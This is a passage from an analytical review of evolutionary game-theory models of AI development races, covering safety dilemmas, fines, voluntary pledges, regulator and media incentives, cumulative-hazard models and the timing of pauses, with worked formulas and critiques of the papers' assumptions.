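Part of this conclusion, the model's most surprising for policy, rests on a detail in the payoffs. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one works unsafely in every round except the first, yet the published payoffs give it no risk of disaster. *Humans Are More Diverse*, which uses a later version of the game, states explicitly that only developers that win or tie can suffer the disaster, and that a loser keeps its revenue however unsafely it worked. This rule may be defensible when the prize is what matters, but in a long race the prize matters little, and the rule gives the conditional strategy nearly all the benefits of unsafe work without the danger. If the conditional strategy carried the same risk as the unsafe one, its threshold would rise to the group's threshold,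 which is 0.50 without detection, and the conflict would disappear when only these two strategies are compared. The conflict at moderate detection would remain, because the always-safe strategy wins there without help.

The calculation has a second weakness in long races, because it assumes that one strategy always takes over before the next mutation. At a detection probability of 0.5 and a disaster probability of 0.1, a lone unsafe developer does better than its safe rivals and a lone safe developer does better than its unsafe ones, so the two behaviours can coexist. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), a review of the mathematics, notes that in games of this type the time to a complete takeover grows exponentially with population size. The assumption then fails, though the error is slight with 100 developers and the small payoff differences of a long race. It would grow with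 stronger copying or a larger population.

With the usual values, the advice switches from restraining risk to encouraging it when the race lasts roughly 10,000 rounds. Nobody knows how long a round lasts, so a regulator would have to judge the ratio of prize to revenue instead. In *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, Han, Santos and colleagues treat chess and self-driving cars as short races and expect an AI that can do anything humans do to take very long. Someone who expects such an AI within a few years, and expects it to be worth more than everything sold before it, would have to treat it as a short race too and reverse the advice. Han, Santos and colleagues also admit that a regulator who knows the timescale still needs estimates of the risk and of the gain from taking it.

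### More developers and shared disasters

With N developers in each race instead of two, the first boundary of the short race stays at 1 − 1/s. The second becomes

p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

For two developers N·H_N equals 3, which gives the earlier formula. At s = 1.5 the boundary rises quickly:

| Developers in the race | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.78 |
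| 3 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 to 0.98 |

A single unsafe developer is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. Extra teams could sometimes make the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but they never do here because the developers are equally capable.

In a long race, adding competitors also enlarges the dilemma zone, but by making safe development unprofitable. N safe developers share one revenue b and each pays c, so they profit only if b is larger than Nc. With the usual b = 4 and c = 1, four safe developers would only break even, and Han and colleagues raise b to 6 for races between five developers. The result depends on the market staying the same size however many companies enter it. If new companies brought new customers, the effect would weaken or disappear.

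So far a disaster has hurt only the developer that caused it, but Han and colleagues also let it destroy a fraction γ of a safe rival's earnings. This changes neither boundary in a short race, because a safe developer facing an unsafe rival would not win the prize anyway and so has almost nothing to lose. In a long race, sharing the damage makes safe work less rewarding, and more developers become unsafe. At γ = 1 the threshold for the conditionally safe strategy equals the group's threshold, and they report that the dilemma zone disappears and the developers' total payoff rises. They infer that shared risk reduces the need for regulation.

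That inference would alarm most regulators, and the way the extension treats two unsafe developers gives a reason to doubt it. Their payoff stays exactly as it was, as if their combined recklessness were no more dangerous than that of one. Suppose instead that each of them can independently cause a disaster that ruins both. Both then survive with probability (1 − p_r)², and in a short race the group does better with everyone safe whenever

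p_r > 1 − 1/√s.

At s = 1.5 that is 0.18 instead of 0.33. The boundary for what copying selects falls less, from 0.78 to 0.71, so the dilemma zone widens. The claim that sharing the damage makes no difference in a short race therefore holds only for a particular kind of sharing.

### Algebra and assumptions

The boundaries follow algebraically from the payoffs and the copying rule, so they can be checked without data, but algebra alone is not enough to support the conclusions about regulation.

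The first boundary, and with it the whole innovation zone, depends on averaging payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but get it sooner, and averaging treats a prize that arrives 1.5 times as fast as worth 1.5 times as much. This makes sense if developers go straight from one race to the next. For a race that happens once, adding up each developer's total payoff is more natural. Two safe developers then get B/2 each and two unsafe ones (1 − p_r)·B/2, so the group does better with everyone safe at any disaster probability above zero. Copying selects safe behaviour only above 2/3, whatever the speed advantage, so the innovation zone disappears and everything below 2/3 is a dilemma. People do benefit from getting a useful technology earlier, so the right value for speed is probably somewhere between these two versions. A regulator told that a race is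 in the innovation zone should ask how much value the model assigns to finishing earlier.

In these models, "better for the group" means better for the developers. In the basic model, a developer that suffers a disaster loses its own winnings and the others are unaffected. In the version where damage is shared, it spreads only to competitors. The payoffs leave out losses to people outside the race, and including them would lower the disaster probability at which safety becomes worthwhile. This omission matters most for the recommendation to encourage risk in long races, which is based on a gain to developers worth a fraction of one round's revenue.

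The compliance zone depends on imitation. At a disaster probability of 0.9, two unsafe developers earn 7.7 each per round, and one that turned safe on its own would earn 0.6, because it would lose every race. A company that planned ahead would therefore stay unsafe as long as it expected its rivals to do so. All-safe is also an equilibrium, and a much better one, but no planner gains by switching to it alone. Imitators reach it by luck, because about 18 of the 100 developers must turn safe before safe developers earn more than unsafe ones. With β = 0.1, a lone safe developer sets off a complete takeover about once in 6,600 attempts. The reverse takeover is far rarer, so the long-run calculation gives a safe population. That calculation leaves out how many mutations the developers must wait for, and a race for a single prize may end before enough of them occur.

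Imitation describes reasonably well how many small firms behave when they watch each other's results. It is harder to defend for a few large laboratories that plan ahead. It also requires that a company can watch others finish many races before it settles on a way of working.

Finally, W doesn't depend on what the developers do. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, relax this a little by having the race continue with probability ω after each round, so that W = 1/(1 − ω) is only the average length and no developer knows which round will be the last. But unsafe work still can't lengthen the race. Han and colleagues acknowledge in the original analysis that it might, for instance if exposed misconduct made the public distrust the whole field, and that a goal such as general AI may require winning several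 races of different lengths. If one company's accident set everyone back by years, unsafe work would lose part of its speed advantage, and both boundaries would move down.

### Uneven networks of competitors

The boundaries also assume that every developer races every other equally often, but real companies compete in some markets and stay out of others. In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) put developers on networks where each one races only its neighbours and can copy only them. The equations then have no simple solution, so the researchers simulated the always-safe and always-unsafe strategies and averaged the results over many runs.

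Placing 1,024 developers on a square grid, with four neighbours each, changed almost nothing compared with the fully mixed population. The next simulations used networks of 1,000 developers in which most have a few links and a small number, the hubs, have very many. In short races on these networks, safe behaviour appeared across a much wider range of disaster probabilities. Unsafe work still took over in part of the dilemma zone, but that part was smaller. In long races, more developers took risks where this benefited the group, and some also did so where it didn't. The effects were strongest in networks where a developer's neighbours also tend to compete with each other.

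The payoffs in the earlier example suggest why hubs matter in a short race. A hub runs many races at once and adds up the payoffs, so its neighbours tend to copy it. An unsafe hub does worse once it is copied, because its imitators become unsafe rivals and its payoff per race falls from 61 to 31. Copying helps a safe hub, since neighbours against whom it got almost nothing become safe rivals, and its payoff in those races rises to 51.

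Cimpeanu and colleagues then fixed some developers as permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In the dilemma zone of a short race, making these hubs safe sharply reduced unsafe work across the network, and adding less connected developers after that had little further effect. In the innovation zone, where the group would do better with unsafe work, the same measure did harm more gradually. They conclude that a regulator who doesn't know which zone a race is in could do a lot of good by holding a few influential developers to safe practice. Long races are a clear exception, because a single permanently safe developer in the largest hub (0.1% of the population) was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where this left the group worse off.

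These results depend on adding up each hub's payoffs from all its neighbours. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the results were nearly the same as in the fully mixed population. Which measure is more realistic depends on whether companies imitate the competitor with the largest total profit or the one that earns most per market. A company that competes in twenty markets also has to pay for twenty products, which suggests a measure between the two.

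The networks also probably don't resemble the race at the frontier. Only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models, and nearly all of them compete directly with each other, so the fully mixed population is the better approximation. The network results seem more relevant to the thousands of firms that build products on those models, where a few large companies compete in many markets and most others compete in one or two.

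## Adding regulation to the race: fines, rewards, pledges and inspectors

Cimpeanu and colleagues assumed that some developers always act safely, without asking who would make them do so. Modellers of regulation have to specify this, usually in one of four ways. A fine or subsidy changes a payoff. Inspections change the chance that unsafe work is detected. A voluntary pledge adds strategies, including signing and then cheating. A regulator with its own budget and interests adds a player, whose behaviour modellers must also explain.

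Detection alone hardly matters in a short DSAIR race, so an effective rule has to change who wins the prize or how much winning is worth.

### Fines and rewards between rivals

Han and colleagues' study of incentives lets developers punish or reward each other. A punisher works safely and slows down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. This reduces the rival's speed by s_β and the punisher's own speed by s_α. A rewarder also works safely, but it increases a safe rival's speed by s_β, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff, and loses s_α of its own speed. The other values are the same as in the short race.

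Suppose first that punishing costs as much speed as it inflicts. Copying then favours punishers over unsafe developers when

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r), with r = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α),

where r is the number of rounds that the slowed race takes. (The published condition has 2Wr instead of 2W/r, but the line before it shows that this is a misprint.) At s = 1.5, the boundary is 0.78 without punishment. It falls to 0.72 with a sanction of 0.5 and to 0.60 with a sanction of 1. A sanction of 1.5 stops both developers completely and lowers the boundary to 0.33, so punishers are favoured in the whole dilemma zone.

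Han and colleagues point out that strong punishment helps here even when it is inefficient, whereas in most models of cooperation it has to harm the offender much more than the punisher. This result is fragile because it depends on the model averaging payoffs per round. If punishment slows both developers equally without stopping the race, the unsafe developer still wins, but later, which lowers its average payoff. With total payoffs, slowing both equally would change nothing unless it stopped the race. Punishment that slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little doesn't have this problem. With s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1, for example, the punisher moves at speed 0.7 and the offender at 0.5, so the punisher finishes first.

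Copying favours rewarders over unsafe developers when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

At s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6, a reward must therefore add at least 0.8 more to the receiver's speed than it takes from the giver's. Rewarders never last, because an always-safe developer can accept the help, give none back and win the whole prize. Rewarders still do some good, because they displace unsafe developers before always-safe developers replace them. In the dilemma zone, punishment reduced unsafe work at least as well as rewards did, except where rewards slowed the giver a lot but sped up the receiver a great deal.

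The two incentives differ most in the innovation zone, where the developers as a group earn more by taking risks. Rewards left risk-taking in place there, but effective punishment that put little burden on the punisher suppressed it, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. They conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that sanctions suit technologies known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft.

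Their rewards are harmless partly because rewarders die out, but a government programme would not. Suppose a government speeds up every safe developer by 0.5, for instance by giving it computing power. Unsafe developers then have no lead, and safe work takes over at any disaster probability. Each safe developer would now earn 76 a round, and each unsafe one would earn at most 77 even with no risk, so the group would lose almost nothing apart from the cost of the subsidy, which the model leaves out.

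### How large a fine has to be

In this version of the model, a public regulator does the punishing, at no loss to safe developers. It detects all unsafe work and slows any developer who does it by a fixed amount. With s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6, the race is in the dilemma zone. The table shows how this fine changes the two payoff sums that determine which strategy spreads by copying.

| Cut in speed | Speed of unsafe work | Safe: sum of payoffs | Unsafe: sum of payoffs | Copying selects |
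|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 51.6 | 91.8 | Unsafe |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 51.8 | 76.7 | Unsafe |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 51.9 | 67.6 | Unsafe |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 102.0 | 41.6 | Safe |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 152.1 | 20.7 | Safe |

In the third row, for example, the unsafe developer still beats a safe one and earns 0.4 × (110 + 2.1) = 44.8 a round. Against another unsafe developer it earns 0.4 × (55 + 2) = 22.8. The safe developer earns 51 against another safe developer and 0.9 against an unsafe one.

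The fine has to remove the unsafe developer's whole speed advantage, which is a third of its speed here. With any smaller cut, the unsafe developer still finishes first and wins the entire prize. If the sanction starts only in the second round, as in Han and colleagues' version, the offender keeps a head start of half a step, so the cut has to be slightly above 0.505. Putting the reduced speed into the old boundary formula, 1 − 1/(3s), would give a cut of 0.67, which is wrong because the formula assumes that the unsafe developer always wins.

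Once the cut is large enough, a company gets a higher payoff from working safely whatever its rival does. The result therefore holds for companies that plan ahead as well as for imitators, which was not true of the compliance zone.

Perfect detection is a strong assumption. If the regulator notices only a fraction q of unsafe rounds and slows the developer only in those, the cut in speed must be 0.5/q in each of them to average 0.5 over all unsafe rounds. At q = 1/3, this stops the developer completely in the rounds that the regulator notices. At a lower q, the regulator would have to undo earlier progress, for example by making the developer delete a trained model.

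Whistleblowers can raise q. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They concluded that whistleblower programmes work better when they pay rewards, protect whistleblowers and allow anonymous reporting. A modeller could use this as a reason to raise q, but would still have to guess by how much.

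The same calculation gives the clearest case of over-regulation. The necessary cut is 0.5 for any disaster probability below two thirds, so a regulator can't choose a cut that makes developers safe when the probability is 0.6 but doesn't change their behaviour when it is 0.1. At 0.1 the fine also makes everyone safe, and each developer's payoff falls from 69.3 a round to 51, a loss of 26%.

That is true of fines on speed, however, and not of all fines. Suppose the regulator instead charges developers money, B/2W or 50, for every unsafe round, whether or not a disaster follows. Against a safe rival, safe work earns 51. Unsafe work earns only 11 at p_r = 0.6, but it earns 87 at p_r = 0.1, so developers still take risks there. If one ignores the small terms, this fine makes safe work the better choice for a developer exactly when p_r is above 1 − 1/s, whatever the speed advantage s. Safe work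 becomes better for the group at the same threshold. The two match because an unsafe developer deprives a safe rival of half the prize, worth 50 a round, and the fine makes the developer pay for that loss. The developer then weighs the remaining risk as the group would.

So a regulator that knows the value of the prize and the length of the race doesn't need to know which zone the race is in, but these are also hard to estimate. The fine would also total about 3,300 over a race against a safe rival, which is a third of the prize. Developers would owe it before they had won anything, and many could not pay it.

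### Fines only for those who sign

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for another way to deal with the regulator's lack of knowledge. Before a race, two developers can agree to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and only a developer that breaks it is sanctioned. A developer that openly refuses to sign can take risks without punishment.

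The model has five strategies:

- sign and work safely, but leave the punishing to others
- sign, work safely and punish a partner that cheats
- sign and cheat
- refuse to sign and work safely anyway
- refuse to sign and work unsafely

Developers who sign in good faith work unsafely if the rival refuses to sign.

With s = 1.5, openly refusing the pledge and working unsafely dominated at low disaster probabilities. Signing and punishing dominated in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and working safely without a pledge dominated above that. This is close to what the group would choose in every zone. The researchers tried punishment that placed a light burden on the punisher (s_α = 0.3, s_β = 1) and a heavy one (s_α = 1, s_β = 1), and some cheats survived when the burden was heavy. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

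The payoffs show why this works. At p_r = 0.6, two signatories earn 51 each, while a developer that refuses to sign ends up in an unsafe race and earns 30.8. At p_r = 0.1, signatories still earn 51, but developers in an unsafe race earn 69.3. Signing is therefore attractive exactly when the group is better off safe. The fine plays a smaller role than the study's title suggests, since it only deters cheats, who would otherwise earn 61 a round at p_r = 0.6 by exploiting honest signatories. Refusers gain nothing in the dilemma zone because signatories stop acting safely when they meet one.

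The result therefore depends on a threat that many safety-minded companies would not want to make. If signatories worked safely against everyone, a refuser would face no sanction and win every race, as in the original dilemma. A footnote in the study reports similar safety outcomes for such a variant. The payoffs don't support that claim, and the captions in the appendix describe a different change, in which the cheats work safely.

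The model also assumes that a partner or institution notices each breach and can slow down the culprit. It covers only agreements between two developers, and Han and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. If a pledge among six companies lapsed whenever one refused, one refusal would release the other five. Anyone citing this study to support a real pledge, such as the White House accord of September 2026, should check how the signatories would treat companies outside it.

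### Counting people outside the race

Both studies call a fine excessive when it lowers the developers' own payoffs. Han and colleagues justify this narrow measure on the grounds that the risks of an AI race fall more on individual developers or users than on everybody. In their 2026 survey, they similarly argue that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may hit its developers and immediate users first. Even on that view, the measure should include users' payoffs as well as developers'.

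It is easy to add the missing people. Let a disaster in an unsafe race cost outsiders an amount E, and keep everything else the same. Universal safe work is then better when

p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + E/B).

| Cost of a disaster to outsiders | Safe work is better above (s = 1.5) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 |
| As much as the prize | 0.17 |
| 9 times the prize | 0.03 |
| 99 times the prize | 0.003 |

At p_r = 0.1, the speed fine that reduced developers' payoff by 26% becomes worthwhile once a disaster's harm to outsiders is a little over twice the value of the prize. Outsiders also gain from getting a useful technology sooner. Including this gain would raise the boundary again, though never above 0.33 if a disaster also destroys it.

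Over-regulation is therefore a real possibility for products whose failures mainly hurt the company that makes them. The innovation zone nearly vanishes for systems whose failure could cause public losses many times larger than the winner's earnings. For such systems, a finding that fines stifle useful risk-taking depends almost entirely on whose losses the modeller counted.

### Regulators who need a reason to regulate

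The models so far assume that the regulator does its job without being paid for it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It leaves out the race for a prize and models three populations of 100 each: users who adopt an AI system or don't, developers who follow the safety rules or don't, and regulators who enforce the rules properly or don't. In each population, members copy whoever does better.

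When a user adopts a system, the developer earns 4 and the regulator receives 4 in funding. The user gains 4 if the system is safe and 4ε if it is unsafe, where a negative ε means that unsafe AI does harm. Following the rules lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5. Enforcing them lowers the regulator's payoff by c_R, plus a further v = 0.5 whenever it punishes a developer. A developer caught breaking the rules loses u = 1.5.

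Let x be the share of users who adopt and y the share of developers who follow the rules. Compared with cutting corners, enforcing the rules changes a regulator's payoff by

−c_R − x(1 − y)v.

This is always negative, because the regulator bears the costs and gets the same funding either way. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and developers stop complying, however large the fine. Users then abandon unsafe AI if it does harm, but adopt it if it still has some value.

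One remedy is a reward, b_fo, for each unsafe developer that a regulator catches. The difference becomes

−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v),

which can be positive, but only while there are unsafe developers to catch. Once everyone complies, enforcement no longer pays, regulators relax, unsafe work returns, and the reward becomes attractive again. With c_R = 0.5 and b_fo − v = 1.5, Alalawi and colleagues found such cycles when half of each population started out cooperative. At ε = −0.5, starting from a tenth instead led to a market with no users, no enforcement and no safe products.

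When all users adopt, the share of unsafe developers, averaged over a cycle, is c_R/(b_fo − v), or one third with these numbers. This share doesn't depend on the fine u, so doubling the fine leaves it unchanged and halves the average share of regulators who enforce, from a third to a sixth. Raising the regulators' net reward, b_fo − v, from 1.5 to 5 would cut the average share of unsafe developers from a third to a tenth.

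The other remedy is for users to check a regulator's record and adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules. A regulator that cuts corners then loses its funding. When everyone complies and all users adopt on this condition, enforcing changes the regulator's payoff by 4 − c_R, where c_R is the cost of enforcement. The regulator therefore gains from enforcing if c_R is below 4, even when there are no offenders to catch. At c_R = 0.5, this produced full adoption, safe products and active regulators, with or without a reward for catching offenders. At c_R = 5, the remedy failed because enforcement cost more than the funding it secured. Adoption even fell where unsafe AI still had some value to users, because they now avoided systems that no one had checked.

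This mechanism fits a private auditor whose income depends on its reputation better than a government agency whose budget comes from parliament. Fines can also be much smaller than in the race model. A fine of 1.5 is enough here because breaking the rules saves only 0.5, whereas an unsafe winner in the short race collects 150 a round. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't fully capture the race between companies, and that real companies might move abroad to escape strict rules.

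### Who checks, and who pays for it

Checking a regulator's record is free in that model, but *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives checking a cost. Users deal with the same developer many times, and the paper defines trust as checking less often. In its model, safe and widely adopted AI arises when the penalty for unsafe work exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can still afford to check occasionally. The payoffs suggest why both conditions are necessary. If the penalty is too small, users who check make developers safe, other users then save money by not checking, and developers exploit them. If nobody checks, users who have left an unsafe market have no cheap way to find out that it has become safe.

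Journalists could do the checking for everyone. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators who can investigate either developers or regulators. Reliable reporting on developers made formal enforcement unnecessary, while reliable reporting on regulators kept them working under most conditions. Commentators need an incentive too, however. Investigating pays for them only if

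(share of users who follow them) × p_w × (b_I + c_w) > c_I,

where p_w is the chance that a lazy report is wrong, b_I and c_w are the reputational gain and loss from right and wrong reports, and c_I is the cost of investigating. With p_w = 0.5, b_I = c_w = 1 and c_I = 0.5, more than half of all users have to follow them. If an investigation costs 5, it doesn't pay even when b_I is also 5 and everyone follows.

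*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models news media without a regulator. Users can pay for news that is right 90% of the time or rely on free news that is no more accurate than chance. Reliable coverage often led to safe products, but users then stopped paying for it, unsafe developers returned, and the cycle began again. Of about 1.17 million starting points, 38.6% ended with only unsafe products and no users. Simulations of finite populations, in which developers and users occasionally try something new, could escape from that state. The media can therefore usefully supplement regulation but cannot reliably replace it. The model covers only harm to users.

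Professional auditors avoid some of these problems because inspection is their job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that independent auditors separate judgements about safety from a developer's commercial interests, and points to government testers in Britain and the United States who found problems that developers fixed before release. This supports assuming in a race model that auditors have some chance of detecting problems. It doesn't show whether auditors paid by developers would stay strict, which is the same incentive problem that regulators have.

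Auditors may also measure the wrong thing. In *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026), an AI system that tries to please its users competes with one that runs each request through a built-in audit of possible harms. Once nearly everyone has adopted the audited system, the community doesn't switch back. This lock-in can protect people if the audit weighs harms as the community does, although harms that appear only after the switch may become permanent. If the weights are wrong, the community is stuck with a system that passes every audit but makes the community worse off.

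## Modelling disaster as a risk that builds up over time

In Han and colleagues' race models, a developer that always works unsafely faces the same chance of disaster whether the race lasts two years or twenty. To compare an early pause with a late one, a model needs a hazard rate that changes as AI becomes more capable and people learn to control it.

### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard is the danger from having systems of a given capability in use, and it accumulates over time. Step hazard is the danger from each advance to a higher capability, and it accumulates with the capability gained, however long the advance takes. The distinction goes back to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) illustrates the first with asteroid strikes, which remain a danger for as long as people are exposed to them, and the second with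 the creation of the first superintelligent AI, where the danger is concentrated around a single event.

Suppose capability rises steadily from one level to another over T months, with a state hazard of h per month and a step hazard of k for the whole advance. The cumulative hazard is hT + k. Doubling T doubles hT and leaves k unchanged, so delay never helps.

Delay can help only if people use the time to make AI safer. Suppose safety knowledge reduces both hazards by about 5% a month. The table compares making the same advance in 18 months and in 36, for three mixtures of the two hazards that are equally dangerous at the faster speed.

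| Source of the danger | No learning, 18 months | No learning, 36 months | Learning, 18 months | Learning, 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All state hazard (h = 0.04) | 51% | 76% | 38% | 49% |
| Half and half (h = 0.02, k = 0.36) | 51% | 66% | 38% | 39% |
| All step hazard (k = 0.72) | 51% | 51% | 38% | 28% |

With learning, the slower advance lowers the probability of disaster by ten percentage points if the danger comes from steps, and raises it by eleven if the danger comes from states. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research works can therefore still disagree about a pause.

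### The argument that faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use state hazard to argue that faster technological progress usually makes it less likely that humanity ever destroys itself. If the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology A, each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there:

H = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

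Doubling the speed of progress at every level halves H, unless the hazard rate never falls towards zero or falls too slowly. In that case H is infinite and disaster is eventually certain, so faster progress doesn't change its probability. Stopping progress permanently at any level with a positive hazard rate also makes disaster certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. The hazard rate might well fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this were repeated enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

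The argument is about the chance that a disaster ever happens. Faster progress can still raise the chance of one in the next ten years, which gives people who care mostly about those years a reason to slow down.

It also requires safety progress to speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safeguards improve only with time, however fast technology grows. The hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

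Step hazard weakens the argument further. If the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ, doubling the speed multiplies the total hazard by 2^(ζ − 1). At ζ = 0, which is pure state hazard, the total halves. At ζ = 1, each new technology carries its own risk regardless of what else is under way, so speed makes no difference. Above 1, developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them in turn, so faster progress raises the total.

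Nothing in the model so far guarantees that the hazard rate will fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. While people are poor, the planner accepts new dangers for the sake of growth. As people become richer, further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Long-term survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough as people get richer and putting all further growth into safety would reduce the hazard rate.

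In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the hazard today is 0.1% a year and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead adds 0.7 percentage points to that chance. Including a planner also makes the argument more robust to step hazard. With the example's values, a brief acceleration lowers the total hazard for any ζ below 5 once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption. They warn that their equations exaggerate this effect, because one safety measure protects against all the experiments under way at no extra cost.

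In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) go further, concluding that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive, and may be high if any risky technology already exists.

The argument is a good reply to the view that standing still is safe, but it applies less well to a race between AI companies. The planner's response builds up over decades of rising incomes, while the most dangerous stretch of AI development might last a year or two, and a company that speeds up AI does not also speed up legislatures or safety institutes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model.

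### Gan's takeoff model

Gan's model covers one stretch of development, the takeoff period. It begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering (capability F = 0) and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field (F = 1). It has four parts:

- Computing power K doubles every six months, whatever the company does with it.
- Capability grows at the rate dF/dt = φ(F)·√(xK), where x is the share of computing power that goes to capability research. Because of the square root, four times the computing power only doubles the speed. Better AI also helps with research, so φ rises tenfold over the period.
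- Safety knowledge S grows by 0.086 a month if the company puts 5% of its computing power into safety research.
- The hazard rate is λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S), where h is state hazard and k is step hazard.

A year of safety research adds 1.03 to S, which cuts both hazards at each later level to 36% of what they would have been.

At full speed, a company spends half of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety and the rest on serving customers. The takeoff period then lasts 18 months, and state hazard and step hazard each contribute half of the cumulative hazard of 1.39 (a 75% probability of catastrophe). These values come partly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and partly from Gan's own assumptions. Progress accelerates so much that capability reaches the halfway point only in month 15, and three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months.

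Halving a company's research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 to 22.1 months, because the slower company has more computing power by the time it reaches each level.

### When to pause

The equations make it possible to compare pauses that start at different times. During a pause of L months, capability stays fixed and step hazard is zero. State hazard continues but declines as safety knowledge grows. If h is the state hazard rate when the pause begins, and H_ahead is the hazard that would have followed without it, the pause changes the hazard still to come from H_ahead to

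(h/0.086)·(1 − e^(−0.086·L)) + e^(−0.086·L)·H_ahead.

The first term is the danger during the pause and the second is the danger afterwards. Gan uses this formula for a pause at the start, and sets the speed of safety learning so that a twelve-month pause at that point lowers the probability of disaster to 40%. The 40% is therefore an input, while the results for later pauses follow from the same equations if computing power also stops growing during those pauses, as Gan assumes for the early one.

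| Start of a 12-month pause | Hazard before | Hazard during | Hazard after | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | – | – | 75% |
| Month 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 40% |
| Month 15 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 67% |
| Month 17 | 0.73 | 1.37 | 0.23 | 90% |

In this model, a pause at the start carries almost no risk and makes everything after it safer, but a pause in month 17 holds the company at a very dangerous level for a year when it would otherwise have finished in a month. Any pause that starts after about month 16 does more harm than good. If safety research also stopped during the pause, even the early pause would raise the probability of disaster slightly, to 76%.

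The warning about late pauses is not established, because it depends on the model's assumptions. Gan attributes half of the hazard at every capability level to state hazard. A company at full speed spends very little time at the highest levels, so the state hazard has to be about 18% a month in month 17 to make up that half. If the danger at high capability were assumed to come mainly from training new systems, the state hazard would be much smaller and a late pause could help. The model also assumes that the danger ends when capability reaches 1, for instance because an AI at that level that is still under control can help to align its successors. Without this assumption, there would be no safe endpoint for a late pause to delay.

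### What a month of delay is worth

A company can also delay by doing less research throughout. Gan defines the value of a month as

V = H′(x)/τ(x),

where H′(x) is the cumulative hazard added by a small increase in the research share and τ(x) is the number of months that it saves. Read in the other direction, V is the hazard avoided by arriving one month later. At a research share of 50% it is 8.3% a month, so a month's delay takes 0.083 off the cumulative hazard of 1.39 and lowers the probability of disaster from 75% to about 73%.

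This value is the difference between two effects. Reaching each level with more safety knowledge removes 10.8% a month, and spending longer at each level adds back 2.6%. (The small discrepancy is rounding.)

If safety knowledge doesn't grow, the first effect disappears. The cumulative hazard is then

H(x) = ∫ [h(F)/(dF/dt) + k(F)] dF,

where slower progress makes the first term larger and leaves the second unchanged. V is negative at every research share, and even companies acting together would have no reason to slow down. With learning switched off, Gan's model thus gives the same answer as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic one. They differ because in Gan's model safety improves with the calendar, as in the counterexample. If safety methods improve only when there are better models to study and to help with the research, delay gains little. If they depend on human researchers and institutions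 that need time, it gains a lot.

Learning alone doesn't guarantee that delay helps, either. If there is no step hazard and state hazard is the same at every level of capability, the danger in a given month doesn't depend on how fast capability grows, and finishing later only adds more months of danger. Delay can help only if people are learning and the danger comes from steps or rises with capability.

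### Three companies and an 8.3% hurdle

Gan then models the race with three companies. Each chooses a research share for the whole takeoff period, and a disaster at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain. A company that survives has a business worth B and may also win a prize worth 3B for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^0.075, or about 1.08. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all are level.

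If one company chose to finish a month later, it would lose 0.25% of its expected payoff because money later is worth less than money now. Its chance of winning would also fall by about 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of 3B, that is a loss of 0.05B, or 2.5% of the 2B it can expect when all companies are level. The total loss is 2.75% of its expected payoff.

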